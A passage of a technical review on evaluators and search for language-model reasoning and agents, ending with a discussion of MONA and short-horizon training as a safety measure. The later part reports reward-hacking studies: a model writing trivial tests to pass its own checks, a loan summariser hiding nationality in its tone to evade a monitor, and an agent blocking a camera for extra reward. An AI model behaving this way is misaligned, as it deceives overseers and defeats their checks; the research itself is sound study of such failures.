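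The search can also use blocks only for lookahead and discard them after scoring. *ReST-RL* (2025) proves that partial rollouts scored by a value model tend to estimate a prefix's value with less variance than rollouts that run to the end. Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.5, and a few steps later the value will be either 0.3 or 0.7. Complete rollouts return 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while exact scores after those few steps have a standard deviation of 0.2. A real value model adds its own errors, and averaging over rollouts won't remove them if the model overrates the whole branch.

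Yu and colleagues found contrary evidence. They completed each candidate once and scored the finished solution with the same OVM. This kept a valid candidate more often than scoring the prefix did, by about 2 points on GSM8K and MATH and up to 6 on unfamiliar difficulty levels. Mixing the two scores did worse than using the finished solution's score alone. A single noisy completion was therefore a better guide than the OVM's estimate from the prefix, though it requires the generator to write a complete solution for each candidate.

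### Training on the prefixes that the search visits

A success predictor usually learns from solutions the generator wrote without search. Search then selects unusual prefixes, which the training data may hardly cover. Rohatgi and colleagues show how severe this problem can be using a sequence of binary choices, here 20 of them. Only outputs that begin with ten zeros earn any reward. Of the 1,024 possible endings, one earns about a thousand times as much as each of the others, so a correct sampler should produce that ending half the time.

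Their evaluator is exact for the first ten choices and then gives every ending the same score. Averaged over the generator's own outputs, the ratio of true value to score is off by at most 0.1%, because the generator writes ten zeros only once in 1,024 attempts. Guided by the exact early scores, the search writes ten zeros every time, and the scores then give it no basis for choosing an ending. An accuracy figure from the generator's ordinary output would not reveal the problem.

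The obvious response is to run the search, label the prefixes it visits with rollouts, and retrain the evaluator on them. TS-LLM does something close to this, but it retrains the evaluators after fine-tuning the generator, so the gain may come from matching the evaluators to the new generator rather than from covering the prefixes the search visits. The retraining also has to be repeated, because a search with a new evaluator visits new prefixes.

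### Models and tasks tested

The experiments in which search failed to beat sampling used generators of 7 billion parameters or fewer, evaluators of similar size, and mathematics problems with short solutions (about ten steps on average in Cinquin and colleagues' study). Yu and colleagues note that they didn't test larger evaluators or more training data, either of which might reduce the errors. They also suspect that gaps in the Math-Shepherd labels contributed to their PRM's poor results. Value-Guided Search is the main exception on solution length, using reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters that write thousands of tokens per problem.

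Stronger generators would both help and hinder search. They produce more viable candidates at each step and recover from more of their own mistakes, so a wrong choice is less often fatal, but search has less room to improve the results. Their solutions are also much longer, so a search that scores every line makes hundreds of selections and can tolerate only a tiny risk at each.

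## Evaluators for agents that act over many turns

A language-model agent takes an action, such as clicking a link, running a shell command or editing a file in a code repository, then reads the result and chooses the next action. The value of an unfinished run is still its probability of success under a stated policy, but this value is harder to estimate and to use in search.

In mathematics, the text of a prefix contains the full state, so a generator can continue it any number of times. An agent's state also includes its environment, such as edited files, a shopping basket, or rows in a database. To sample a rollout from the middle of a run, a program must first restore the environment to its state at that point. The environment is also partly random, so the same command can return different output when run again, and the value of a prefix averages over that randomness as well as the generator's.

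Agent runs are long, and the only outcome signal usually comes at the end. Shen, Tang and colleagues (*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, 2026) ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues with tests that check the agent's fix. The runs averaged 61 steps. The agent solved 77 tasks every time and failed 28 every time, so on 105 of the 150 tasks the outcome labels did not show which run was better. In a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (*The Horizon Gap*, 2026) found that across the field, a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks require more decisions.

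Many actions also can't be undone, which limits the searches that are possible. A generator that makes an algebra mistake can start again on the next line, but an agent that has sent an email or placed an order can't take it back.

| Search | What the environment must allow |
|---|---|
| Choosing among proposed next actions | Nothing extra, if the agent executes only the chosen action |
| Best-of-N over whole runs | N separate fresh starts |
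| Stopping a poor run and restarting | A fresh start for each restart |
| Beam search and tree search | A copy of every state worth extending, or a way back to it |

Best-of-N suits coding because each run can produce a patch in its own sandbox, and only the winning patch reaches the real repository. It does not suit booking a flight on a live website, because every completed run would make a real booking.

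### Returning to an earlier state

A tree search on a website has to move between branches. *WebOperator* (2025) says this would ideally be done by undoing every action back to the point where the two branches split and then redoing the actions of the other branch. Undoing is often impossible, so an earlier method by Koh and colleagues (2024) resets the site and replays the whole sequence of actions from the start. Returning once to each depth of a 50-step path this way takes over 1,200 replayed actions. WebOperator replays the path in a parallel browser tab, compares snapshots along the way, and switches the main environment over only if all of them match. Replay is still safe only for actions without lasting effects on the server, because both tabs share it.

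Other systems backtrack using what their environment offers. *BEAP-Agent* (2026) treats a graphical interface as a tree of pages and explores it depth first, returning to the nearest page with untried actions when it runs out of options. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) uses the Back button in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In a database task without such a button, it moves a pointer in the agent's history so that the agent no longer sees the abandoned branch. This restores the text but not the database, so it is safe only after queries that don't change data. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent itself asks to go back and keeps a lesson about what went wrong.

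Containers, which package a program with its files, make coding environments easier to restore, but when Shen and colleagues replayed 94 recorded runs command by command, only 70 (74%) reproduced the recorded outputs and file changes. If each step had a one-in-200 chance of a mismatch, about the same share of 60-step runs would fail.

### AgentPRM: promise and progress

*AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) trains an evaluator on *promise*, the value after an action, and *progress*, the change in value from one step to the next, as in the PAVs of Setlur and colleagues. The paper argues that correctness is the wrong target for an agent's actions. For example, clicking the wrong link is a poor decision, but the Back button undoes it at once.

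The evaluator has a single output, M, and the training loss has a term for each quantity. The first is the squared error between M and an estimated value Q̂. The second is the square of

$$(M_t-M_{t-1})-(\hat Q_t-\hat Q_{t-1})$$

which penalizes errors that differ between neighbouring steps. Overrating two steps in a row by 0.2 adds nothing to this term, whereas overrating one by 0.2 and underrating the next by 0.2 adds 0.16. If the labels were exact, the same scores would minimise both terms, so the progress term changes which errors the network makes and not the quantity it estimates.

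Xi and colleagues motivate the term with an agent that must visit a login page before it can post a comment. They argue that a score for promise alone could discourage the detour. An accurate success predictor would not, because a necessary step doesn't lower the probability of success. The term more likely helps by making the estimates consistent. In their tests with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the term lowered performance under every search method.

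The labels come from complete runs, with no rollouts from intermediate states. The method blends the evaluator's own later predictions with the final outcome. Without discounting, the label for step t is

$$\hat Q_t = M_t+\lambda(M_{t+1}-M_t)+\lambda^2(M_{t+2}-M_{t+1})+\dots$$

where the run's actual outcome replaces the last prediction and λ is 0.95. Suppose the predictions are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 and the run then succeeds. The label for the first of these steps is 0.93, and it would be 0.08 if the run failed. A copied outcome would give 1 or 0.

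The blending doesn't shorten the horizon, because once the predictions are accurate, the later differences average out to zero and the average label equals the true value. But it can slow learning on long runs, because an outcome 60 steps away has a weight of only 0.05 in the label. Xi and colleagues capped their runs at 6 rounds in WebShop and 20 in the other two environments, so they did not test runs that long.

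They searched with beams of several sizes. The table gives results for the 3-billion-parameter generator, where 8 × 8 means keeping 8 prefixes and sampling 8 actions from each. The value model learned from outcomes copied to every step. The BabyAI figures are rewards, and the others are success rates.

| Evaluator | WebShop, 2 × 2 | WebShop, 8 × 8 | BabyAI, 8 × 8 | TextCraft, 8 × 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
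| ORM | 51.0 | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| Value model | 50.5 | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 61.0 | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

BabyAI is a grid world in which an agent follows instructions, and TextCraft uses Minecraft's crafting recipes. With about 100 test tasks per environment, the gaps on WebShop and TextCraft are too large to be chance, but the 0.7-point lead on BabyAI means little. Wider search also lowered success when the evaluator was poor. With a 0.5-billion-parameter generator on WebShop, the ORM's success rate fell from 19.5% at 2 × 2 to 8.0% at 8 × 8, while the fine-tuned generator reached 30.5% without search.

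AgentPRM's labels also beat rollout labels on WebShop, 76.0% to 70.5%, and required about half as many sampled tokens. But the comparison changes two things at once, because the rollout labels were also hard labels. Using 16 rollouts per step makes even more of them 1 than Math-Shepherd's eight would.

The method assumes that the same action always has the same effect. The progress term relies on this assumption because it treats the value before an action as equal to the value after the previous one. Suppose an agent runs a search that has even odds of finding something useful, so its value is 0.5. If it does, the value rises to 0.8 before the agent does anything else. The next action then gets credit for 0.3 of progress even if it contributes nothing.

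### AgentRM: labels from tree search

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) use tree search to label training data for an evaluator. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 agent builds a tree for each training task, using MCTS with rollouts. Xia and colleagues then discard rarely visited states and train the evaluator to predict the average reward of each remaining state.

These labels differ from plain rollout values in two ways. First, the tree visits promising branches more often, so the averages are closer to what the agent achieves with some search. Second, most of the environments report the percentage of the task completed, so the evaluator predicts expected completion, and runs that finish only part of the task still get credit.

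Xia and colleagues trained their evaluator on three environments and tested it on nine. With the original Llama model as generator, the average score was 52.7 with greedy decoding, 61.5 when the evaluator picked the best of five runs, and 63.3 with a 5 × 5 beam search. When an untrained model of the same size picked from the five runs, the score was 52.1, so the gain came from training. On tool-operation tasks, which involve to-do lists and spreadsheets, beam search scored 40.6, below greedy decoding at 41.6 and best-of-5 at 43.9.

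The evaluator transferred to other generators, although it had learned only from the 8-billion-parameter agent. It raised the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model by an average of 12.6 points. It raised the score of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model by an average of 7.2 points, but that model's score on tool-query tasks fell from 80.0 to 48.3.

The evaluator normally scores an action without seeing its result. In an ablation, showing it the result raised the best-of-5 average only from 61.5 to 62.0. An agent could therefore compare several proposed actions before executing any of them and lose little accuracy, which matters when actions can't be undone.

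### Predicting a coding agent's reward before it finishes

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026) introduced Contextual Early Reward (CER), which predicts whether an unfinished coding run will pass the final tests without training a value network. A language model reads a group of unfinished runs on the same task, writes a weighted list of criteria that distinguish them, and scores each run on every criterion with evidence from the transcript. One criterion might be whether the agent reproduced the bug or checked its edit against the existing tests.

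The language-model judge also gets lessons from past tasks. Yao and colleagues looked for groups of past runs that the judge had ranked worse than chance. A stronger model compared the runs in each group with their test results and wrote a lesson about which evidence to trust. Yao and colleagues kept the lesson only if it improved the judge's ranking of that group.

The search runs in rounds of 20 steps. In each round the agent writes eight continuations, split among the best prefixes so far, and CER scores them against shared criteria. If several tie, CER adds criteria to separate them. It drops any continuation that scores worse than its parent, and at the end the agent completes the best prefix.

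The table shows, for two open models, the share of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the chosen run solved and the millions of tokens used per task. Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters. The OpenHands Critic, a value model trained on outcomes, here scores the first 20 steps of eight runs. Adaptive Rubrics, the strongest baseline, scores eight finished runs.

| Selection method | Nemotron 3 Ultra (%) | Tokens (millions) | Qwen 3.6 27B (%) | Tokens (millions) |
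|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random run | 58.6 | 3.15 | 64.5 | 0.64 |
| OpenHands Critic, 20 steps | 57.8 | 3.91 | 64.2 | 1.57 |
| Adaptive Rubrics, finished runs | 63.4 | 25.95 | 69.4 | 5.38 |
| CER, 20 steps | 64.8 | 3.96 | 68.6 | 1.89 |
| CER, 60 steps | 67.6 | 9.14 | 71.4 | 5.01 |
| Perfect choice among eight runs | 76.2 | 25.19 | 78.6 | 5.11 |

For Nemotron, reading 20 steps of each candidate matched the best method that read complete runs, using 15% of the tokens. The trained value model did no better than picking at random. Yao and colleagues point to a mismatch between such models' training data and the agents they score, so this result isn't evidence against value models trained on the same agent.

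Many runs have already ended by the later cutoffs, so the results there partly reflect finished runs. At 60 steps, all eight of Qwen's candidates were still unfinished on only 17 of the 500 tasks. A fairer test keeps only tasks on which every candidate was unfinished. On those tasks, CER led Adaptive Rubrics by 1.8 to 2.2 points at every cutoff with Nemotron. With Qwen, CER trailed by 1.1 points at 20 steps and led by 2.1 at 40.

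Comparing runs side by side accounts for much of the gain. When CER judged each continuation on its own, the average over the four cutoffs fell by 4.0 points for Nemotron and 3.0 for Qwen. With 100 tasks, each drop amounts to three or four tasks.

Yao and colleagues also studied how early an agent's outcome can be predicted. On the same benchmark, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen agent typically began editing at step 22 and testing its edits at step 28. Before that, the transcript is mostly exploration, which predicts the outcome only weakly. Even a score that counted how many of the right files the agent had opened, using the correct solution to identify them, reached an AUROC of only 0.608, at step 25.

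They then used CER scores as training rewards for that agent and cut each run off at a fixed step. With cutoffs at 10, 20, 30 and 40 steps, the trained agents solved 48.1%, 48.3%, 49.8% and 52.7% of the test tasks in one data split. Across three splits, the 40-step version averaged 51.6% and used about half the tokens of training on complete runs and test results, which averaged 49.7%. CER scores and test results matched on which of two runs was better only 61% of the time, so CER is a noisy predictor even when it is useful.

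### Why the scores don't compare across lengths

To test whether CER could score different points of one run, Yao and colleagues took one Nemotron run for each of the 500 tasks and scored it every 10 steps, without a comparison group. They used the same past lessons at every point of a run. The mean score rose from 0.431 at step 10 to 0.852 at step 100, although the runs' outcomes were the same throughout.

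If the scores were accurate, their average over all runs would stay at about 59%, the share of this model's runs that succeed, even as individual scores rose and fell. Instead, the scores were too low early and far too high late. Yao and colleagues attribute the rise to length bias, meaning that the judge gives longer runs higher scores.

The prediction loss (cross-entropy) rose from 0.755 to 3.514 over the same steps. This loss is the average of −log of the probability that the score gave to the actual outcome. A constant score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.693, so the scores at step 10 were already slightly worse than a constant 0.5. A loss of 3.514 requires many failing runs to have scores extremely close to 1.

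Such scores can still rank runs at a shared cutoff. Suppose the score is the true value plus an error that depends only on the task and the step:

$$s(h_t) = V(h_t) + b_t$$

Here h_t is the run up to step t. Two runs of the same length have the same error b_t, so it cancels when they are compared, but it doesn't cancel between runs of different lengths. If we take the gap between the mean score and 0.59 as the error, scores are about 0.16 too low at step 10 and 0.27 too high at step 100. A run with a value of 0.8 at step 10 would score about 0.65, and one with a value of 0.4 at step 100 about 0.67, so a search that compared them would continue the worse run.

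Beam search can tolerate this bias because it compares prefixes after the same number of steps. Best-first search can't, because it extends the highest-scoring prefix anywhere in the tree, so it compares prefixes of different lengths. The same problem arises in CER when it checks a continuation against its parent, which is 20 steps shorter. For this check, the judge compares the two directly and gives 0.5 for no progress. Subtracting the average error at each step would also help, but estimating that average takes a group of runs at every step.

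Even when runs are compared at the same cutoff, the judge's error cancels only if it is the same for every run. If the judge overrates verbose runs or runs that confidently claim success, the ranking will be wrong too.

### Stopping a poor run early

An early score can also help decide whether to continue a run. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) trains a monitor to predict failure at each step from the issue, the last eight steps and the latest code change. The monitor learns from both the final outcome and the number of tests the code passes partway through. According to *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), this method saves 14.6% to 20.4% of tokens when the monitor wrongly stops 5% of successful runs. *Divergent Paths* (2026) stops a run only when it predicts the outcome with at least 90% confidence. On two benchmarks of tool-using agents,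 this stopped 45% and 37% of runs early and saved 20% and 16% of the steps. The predictions for the stopped runs were correct 84% and 90% of the time.

These gains may come from recognising hard tasks, as with the early classifiers for mathematics. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on 147,002 recorded coding runs in *Continue or Restart?*. They compared successful and failed attempts at the same task after 20,000 tokens, when the agent had already run a test in 88% of the runs in their main dataset. Simple features and a small fine-tuned language model like the one in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* both ranked the attempts no better than chance (AUC about 0.50).

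Restarting also has to make up for the work it discards. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed restart policies under fixed token budgets. With a budget of 75,000 tokens, for example, a run stopped at 20,000 leaves 55,000 for its replacement. Restarts chosen by the predictor beat random restarts by up to 1.98 percentage points, almost entirely because the predictor stopped fewer runs on easy tasks. Letting every run continue beat both policies in 216 of 224 settings.

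CER's results at 20 steps suggest that there is some early signal. The studies differ in agents, cutoffs and predictors, but the most likely explanation for the discrepancy is that a large model comparing eight transcripts side by side detects differences that action counts and a 0.6-billion-parameter monitor miss.

Shen and colleagues measured the true values directly by resuming failed runs many times from reconstructed intermediate states and plotting the agent's success rate along the run. Restarting is worthwhile when a fresh run is more likely than the current one to succeed within the remaining budget. At the points where their measurements favoured restarting, doing so raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Each curve took 331 continuations on average, so the method is impractical for deciding when to restart, but it can be used to test predictors that need less computation.

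They also asked four strong language models to mark the first mistake in each failed run. Of the 95 marked steps they tested, 64 showed no drop in the success rate, so the step a judge marks as the first mistake is often not where the agent lost its chance of success. Restarting at a marked step lowered expected success by 0.03 to 0.08.

Each of the 47 failed runs reached a point after which the agent's chance of success was below 15%, with 95% confidence. That point could come later for a stronger agent or with a larger budget.

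Restarting an agent can work better if it keeps its earlier code edits. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a result from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* in which restarts that kept the edits raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarts from scratch reached only 66.8%. Keeping the edits avoids repeating the exploration, though it can also carry over a wrong idea.

### Choosing the next action

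*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) scores candidate actions before the agent executes them. A model writes a rubric for each issue, covering which files and functions should matter, what kind of edit to expect, and how many steps are reasonable. The evaluator learns from pairs of finished runs. Some pairs are labeled by outcome, with one run that passed the tests and one that failed. Others are labeled by process, with a language-model judge using the rubric to choose the run in which the agent worked better.

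At each step, the agent proposes several actions, and the evaluator scores the run so far with each action added. The search then samples an action with probability proportional to

$$\pi(a)\,e^{\beta u(a)}$$

where π is the agent's own probability for the action, u is the evaluator's score and β sets the strength of the guidance. If the agent gives two actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and their scores are 0.3 and 0.7, then β = 2 raises the second action's chance from 40% to 60%. All the candidates extend the same run by one action, so length bias can't affect the comparison.

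| Model and method | Issues solved (%) | Minutes per issue | Actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, one greedy run | 38.9 | 18.7 | 67 |
| 4B, parallel runs | 40.2 | 54.1 | 376 |
| 4B, guided actions | 40.7 | 31.6 | 119 |
| 30B, one greedy run | 63.5 | 22.4 | 70 |
| 30B, parallel runs | 69.9 | 63.8 | 392 |
| 30B, guided actions | 71.2 | 36.5 | 128 |

Guided selection and parallel runs solved about the same number of issues, and the gaps of 0.5 and 1.3 points on 500 issues could be due to chance. The evidence that guidance saves work is stronger, because it executed about a third as many actions. One risk is that the evaluator learned to compare finished runs but here judges unfinished ones, much as an ORM would if a search applied it to prefixes. The results don't isolate the effect of this mismatch.

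*ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether evaluators can tell a good action from a bad one, using 984 pairs of actions from tool-using agents. The two actions in a pair follow the same history, and one is correct while the other is plausible but wrong. In one pair, the user wants to copy files into a folder. The wrong action calls the copy tool with full file paths, and the right one first changes to the directory that contains the files, because the tool accepts only local names. Both actions reflect what the user wanted, so an evaluator has to know the tool's rules to choose correctly.

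PRMs from other domains did about as well as guessing. Averaged over the four parts of the benchmark, the Math-Shepherd model scored 50.9%, Qwen2.5-Math 50.8%, and a PRM for web navigation 49.2%. Three commercial language models averaged 73% to 75%. The best result, 78.6%, came from a 4-billion-parameter evaluator that Li and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning on tool use.

The results on one part of the benchmark, based on function-calling tasks, call for some caution. GPT-5 scored 44.1% there and Claude 4.5 Haiku 45.9%, although both models were part of the panel that checked the labels. The specialised evaluator scored 86.4% after training on other examples from the same part, so it may have learned the benchmark's conventions as well as the tools' rules. It also scored 84.7% on a part it had not trained on, which suggests some of its skill carries over.

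Li and colleagues then used different models to pick the best of eight attempts on two of the underlying task sets. Models that were more accurate on the action pairs improved the agent more, while those below 50% accuracy often made it perform worse than it did with no evaluator.

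## Whether a shallow search with a far-sighted evaluator is short-sighted

A search that writes one step, scores it and commits to it has a search depth of one. Some AI safety researchers consider long-horizon optimisation dangerous in itself and have proposed training methods that avoid it. Whether a one-step search with a success predictor would satisfy them depends on what they expect a short horizon to prevent.

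### Why some researchers want short horizons

The main worry in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. *MONA* distinguishes single-step hacks from multi-step hacks, which require at least two steps, none sufficient alone. Multi-step hacks are harder to catch because each step can look harmless and an early step can corrupt the evaluation of a later one. Developers usually change the reward when they notice a hack, which doesn't address the hacks they miss.

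Carlsmith argues in the report *Scheming AIs* that training a model to pursue long-term goals makes it more likely to acquire goals that reach beyond the training episode, which could give it a motive for faking good behaviour. He applies this to training on short episodes too, if it is meant to induce long-term optimisation.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an assistant trained to maximise users' total satisfaction. The assistant could raise its score by shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If users instead rate each action separately, a later shift in their preferences doesn't change the reward for the action that caused it, so training doesn't reinforce the manipulation.

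Process supervision rates actions instead of their results. Ought (2022) made the general case for it in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*. One of its examples is a system that advises a business. An outcome-based adviser learns from the returns its decisions eventually bring, while a process-based one learns to imitate decisions that a well-equipped human supervisor approves in advance. Ought also describes an intermediate design, a one-step search in which people propose actions that all look about equally good and a black-box predictor of long-term results, acting as the leaf evaluator, picks one.

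One reader of Ought's post replied that human supervision is scarce and may be better spent on specifying the outcome more carefully than on improving complicated processes.

### What process supervision achieved in 2022

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches on a natural-language task, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K. They measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right answer contained a reasoning mistake, which a check of the final answer would miss. For the second measure, people checked 200 correctly answered problems per model. For example, one model reached the right number of face masks after writing that "there are 2 days in a day".

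Human labellers created the PRM's training data by marking the first step that was wrong or that made the right answer unreachable unless the solution undid it. The second criterion requires looking ahead a little, so it would count 6 ÷ 6 = 1 as a mistake in the Game of 24, although the arithmetic is correct. The ORM's training data labelled every step with the solution's final outcome.

| Training | How the system chose among 96 solutions | Reasoning errors among correct answers (%) | Wrong final answers (%) |
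|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 19.8 | 23.5 |
| Final answers only | ORM | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 11.4 | 22.3 |
| Worked solutions | ORM | 4.4 | 14.8 |
| Worked solutions | PRM | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning on ORM scores | ORM | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Worked solutions, then reinforcement learning on PRM scores | PRM | 3.8 | 12.9 |

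The paper's abstract reports that reasoning errors fell from 14.0% to 3.4%. The 14.0% comes from earlier work with PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model given only a few examples in its prompt. The results table gives 3.4% for a model whose last stage of training and final selection both used an ORM, so the headline result doesn't show that process labels are better than outcome labels. (The paper's conclusion attributes the 3.4% to selection with the PRM, which the table puts at 3.5%.) The differences among the table's last three rows are too small to matter. For those models, the error rate is 0% to 0.5% when counting only errors marked by both raters, and 6.5% to 7.1% when counting errors marked by either.

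Training on worked solutions, a form of process supervision, cut reasoning errors from 19.8% to 11.4% but changed the rate of wrong answers little. Selecting solutions with either reward model then cut reasoning errors to below 5%. The ORM did nearly as well as the PRM because it had learned to predict much the same thing. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the network than working out the answer internally.

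They warn against generalising from this. In arithmetic, a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer, so a predictor of success has to learn, to some extent, to check steps. In other domains, manipulation can raise reported satisfaction, and a predictor of satisfaction would then learn to favour it.

### Outcome supervision under a process name

Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who labels every step can judge the step itself or defer to the outcome. How finely the labels divide a solution is therefore separate from what they are based on.

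Math-Shepherd labels each step only by whether rollouts from it reach the reference answer, and no one judges the step itself. Training a PRM on these labels is therefore outcome supervision, with less noise than copying a solution's outcome to all its steps but more computation.

Farquhar and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a safety perspective. They require that feedback on a step not depend on observing the step's consequences, and list Math-Shepherd and AlphaMath among the methods this excludes.

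Training on labels that judge the step itself can still have a long horizon. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards that follow an action, so an early step gets credit for making later steps look good. MONA changes how training assigns this credit.

### One-step optimisation with an overseer's approval

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It trains a policy to choose the action a in state s that maximises

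$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person or a model. The objective leaves out all later rewards, as a discount factor of 0 would, so any foresight in the policy has to come from the approval or from what the model learned in pretraining.

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what can affect what, to prove which variables a learner has an incentive to control. An ordinary reinforcement learner benefits from controlling every state and reward from the current step to the end of the episode. Under MONA, the learner benefits only from affecting the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. It can still benefit from misleading the overseer about the current action, but not from arranging for an easier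 evaluation ten steps later.

Their Theorem C.3 shows how little a one-step objective limits foresight. Let V* be the highest expected total reward still reachable from a state, and let the approval be the expected V* of the state that the action leads to. The policy then picks the action that maximises

$$r^I(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s')\right]$$

where s' is the next state. But V*(s) is by definition the maximum of this expression over all actions, a relationship known as the Bellman equation. An action that attains the maximum at every step therefore attains the best total over the whole episode. The one-step optimiser behaves exactly like one that plans to the end.

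In a reasoning task where only the final answer earns a reward, r^I is zero until the last step. The rule then reduces to choosing the step after which V*, the best reachable chance of success, is highest. Greedy step selection with a perfect evaluator does the same. In the Game of 24 with 6, 6, 6 and 6, V* is 0 after the step 6 ÷ 6 = 1. After 6 + 6 = 12, it is 1, because 12 + 6 + 6 = 24. An agent that always picks the next step with the highest V* solves every solvable puzzle without searching a second move ahead.

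A real search differs in two ways. It chooses only among the steps it has sampled, and its evaluator usually estimates the generator's own success rate, not the best reachable rate. A companion theorem covers the second difference by showing that if the approval is the value under some expert policy, the one-step optimiser does at least as well as that expert. Errors in the scores then add a loss at every selection, as in the depth bound.

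In Theorem C.3, "best" means best according to the reward that the environment gives, including any reward for hacks, so the theorem is a reason for caution as well as reassurance. In Farquhar and colleagues' gridworld, Camera Dropbox, an agent should push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push two boxes in and collect the reward of 1 twice. Each step subtracts 0.01 and an episode has at most 50 steps, so the agent earns at least 1.5 this way, but less than 1 by doing the task as intended. If approval were computed from V* for this reward, the one-step optimiser would block the camera. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this by computing approval from a policy that was optimal for the intended task, with a penalty for every box after the first.

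### Judgement or observed outcomes

MONA's safety therefore depends on where the approval comes from. An overseer who approves only steps whose usefulness they can see won't reward a plan they don't understand. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three environments. They gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards and changed only how far back those rewards counted toward earlier steps.

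In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for writing thorough ones. After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already sorted and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on held-out ones. It had tried trivial tests too, but passing them added nothing to the reward for the test-writing step. The set-up is somewhat artificial, because the starting prompt told the model to be a bad programmer. Gemini was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it.

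In the second environment, the model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A separate model penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Without using nationality, the best possible average reward was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary learner exceeded that and almost never triggered the penalty, because it had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for applicants of one nationality. When the experimenters changed only the nationality in an application, the ordinary learner's reward fell sharply. MONA's reward stayed near 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect it.

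A further experiment with the loan task is the most relevant to success predictors. Farquhar and colleagues kept the one-step objective but replaced the approval with a rollout. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from the summary, and the result became the summary's reward. Math-Shepherd labels steps the same way, but with eight rollouts instead of one. The hack returned, with the summaries again encoding nationality in their tone and the frozen model's decisions following it.

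Farquhar and colleagues varied the agent's horizon in Camera Dropbox. The agent added up the rewards of the next M steps and the approval of the state it reached, which has the same form as a search M steps deep with a leaf evaluator. Camera blocking became more common as the horizon grew, and when blocking required more boxes, the hack appeared only at longer horizons. Unlike with a success predictor, a deeper search extends the horizon when the leaf score is an overseer's approval, because more of the environment's own rewards then affect the choice.

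These experiments are small, with two steps in the language-model tasks and a 4 × 4 grid in the other. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast from the released data, where the ordinary learner hacked 91.5% of the time and MONA never did. Heath then replaced the exact approval with a learned one, the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked either, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with exact approval. The low figure probably reflects too little training, since the agent trained for about 1,500 steps, compared with roughly a million in the original. The predictors also learned from labels that identified hacking, and such labels are unavailable when nobody can recognise the hack.

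Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of constructing approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of approval | Closest equivalent in a search |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts whether the action would help them finish the task themselves | A person scoring steps against their own plan |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | A person's forecast of success |
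| The overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | A black-box success predictor that the overseer trusts |
| The overseer finishes the task, and the result counts | Rollouts by a person |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the result counts | Rollout labels |
| The agent finishes the task for real, and the result counts | Outcomes copied to every step |

The equivalents are approximate. For written mathematics, the last two rows are nearly the same, because the text is the whole environment and a rollout simulates it perfectly. A success predictor trained on the generator's outcomes still belongs in the last row. If its labels were instead forecasts people made without seeing how the solutions turned out, it would belong in the second row.

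### How far selection can move the output

The experiments above trained the model, whereas a search leaves the generator's weights unchanged and selects among samples the generator would have written anyway. This is the best argument for treating the search as a weaker form of optimisation, and it can be quantified.

Best-of-N can return a particular solution only if that solution is among the N samples. The chance of that is at most N times the chance that the generator writes it in one attempt. Best-of-64 can therefore make any solution at most 64 times as likely. Researchers usually state the change as a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of

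$$\log\frac{p_{\text{search}}(y)}{p_{\text{generator}}(y)}$$

over the solutions y that the search returns. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Since the ratio never exceeds 64, the divergence is at most log 64, or 4.2 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove a tighter bound of

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

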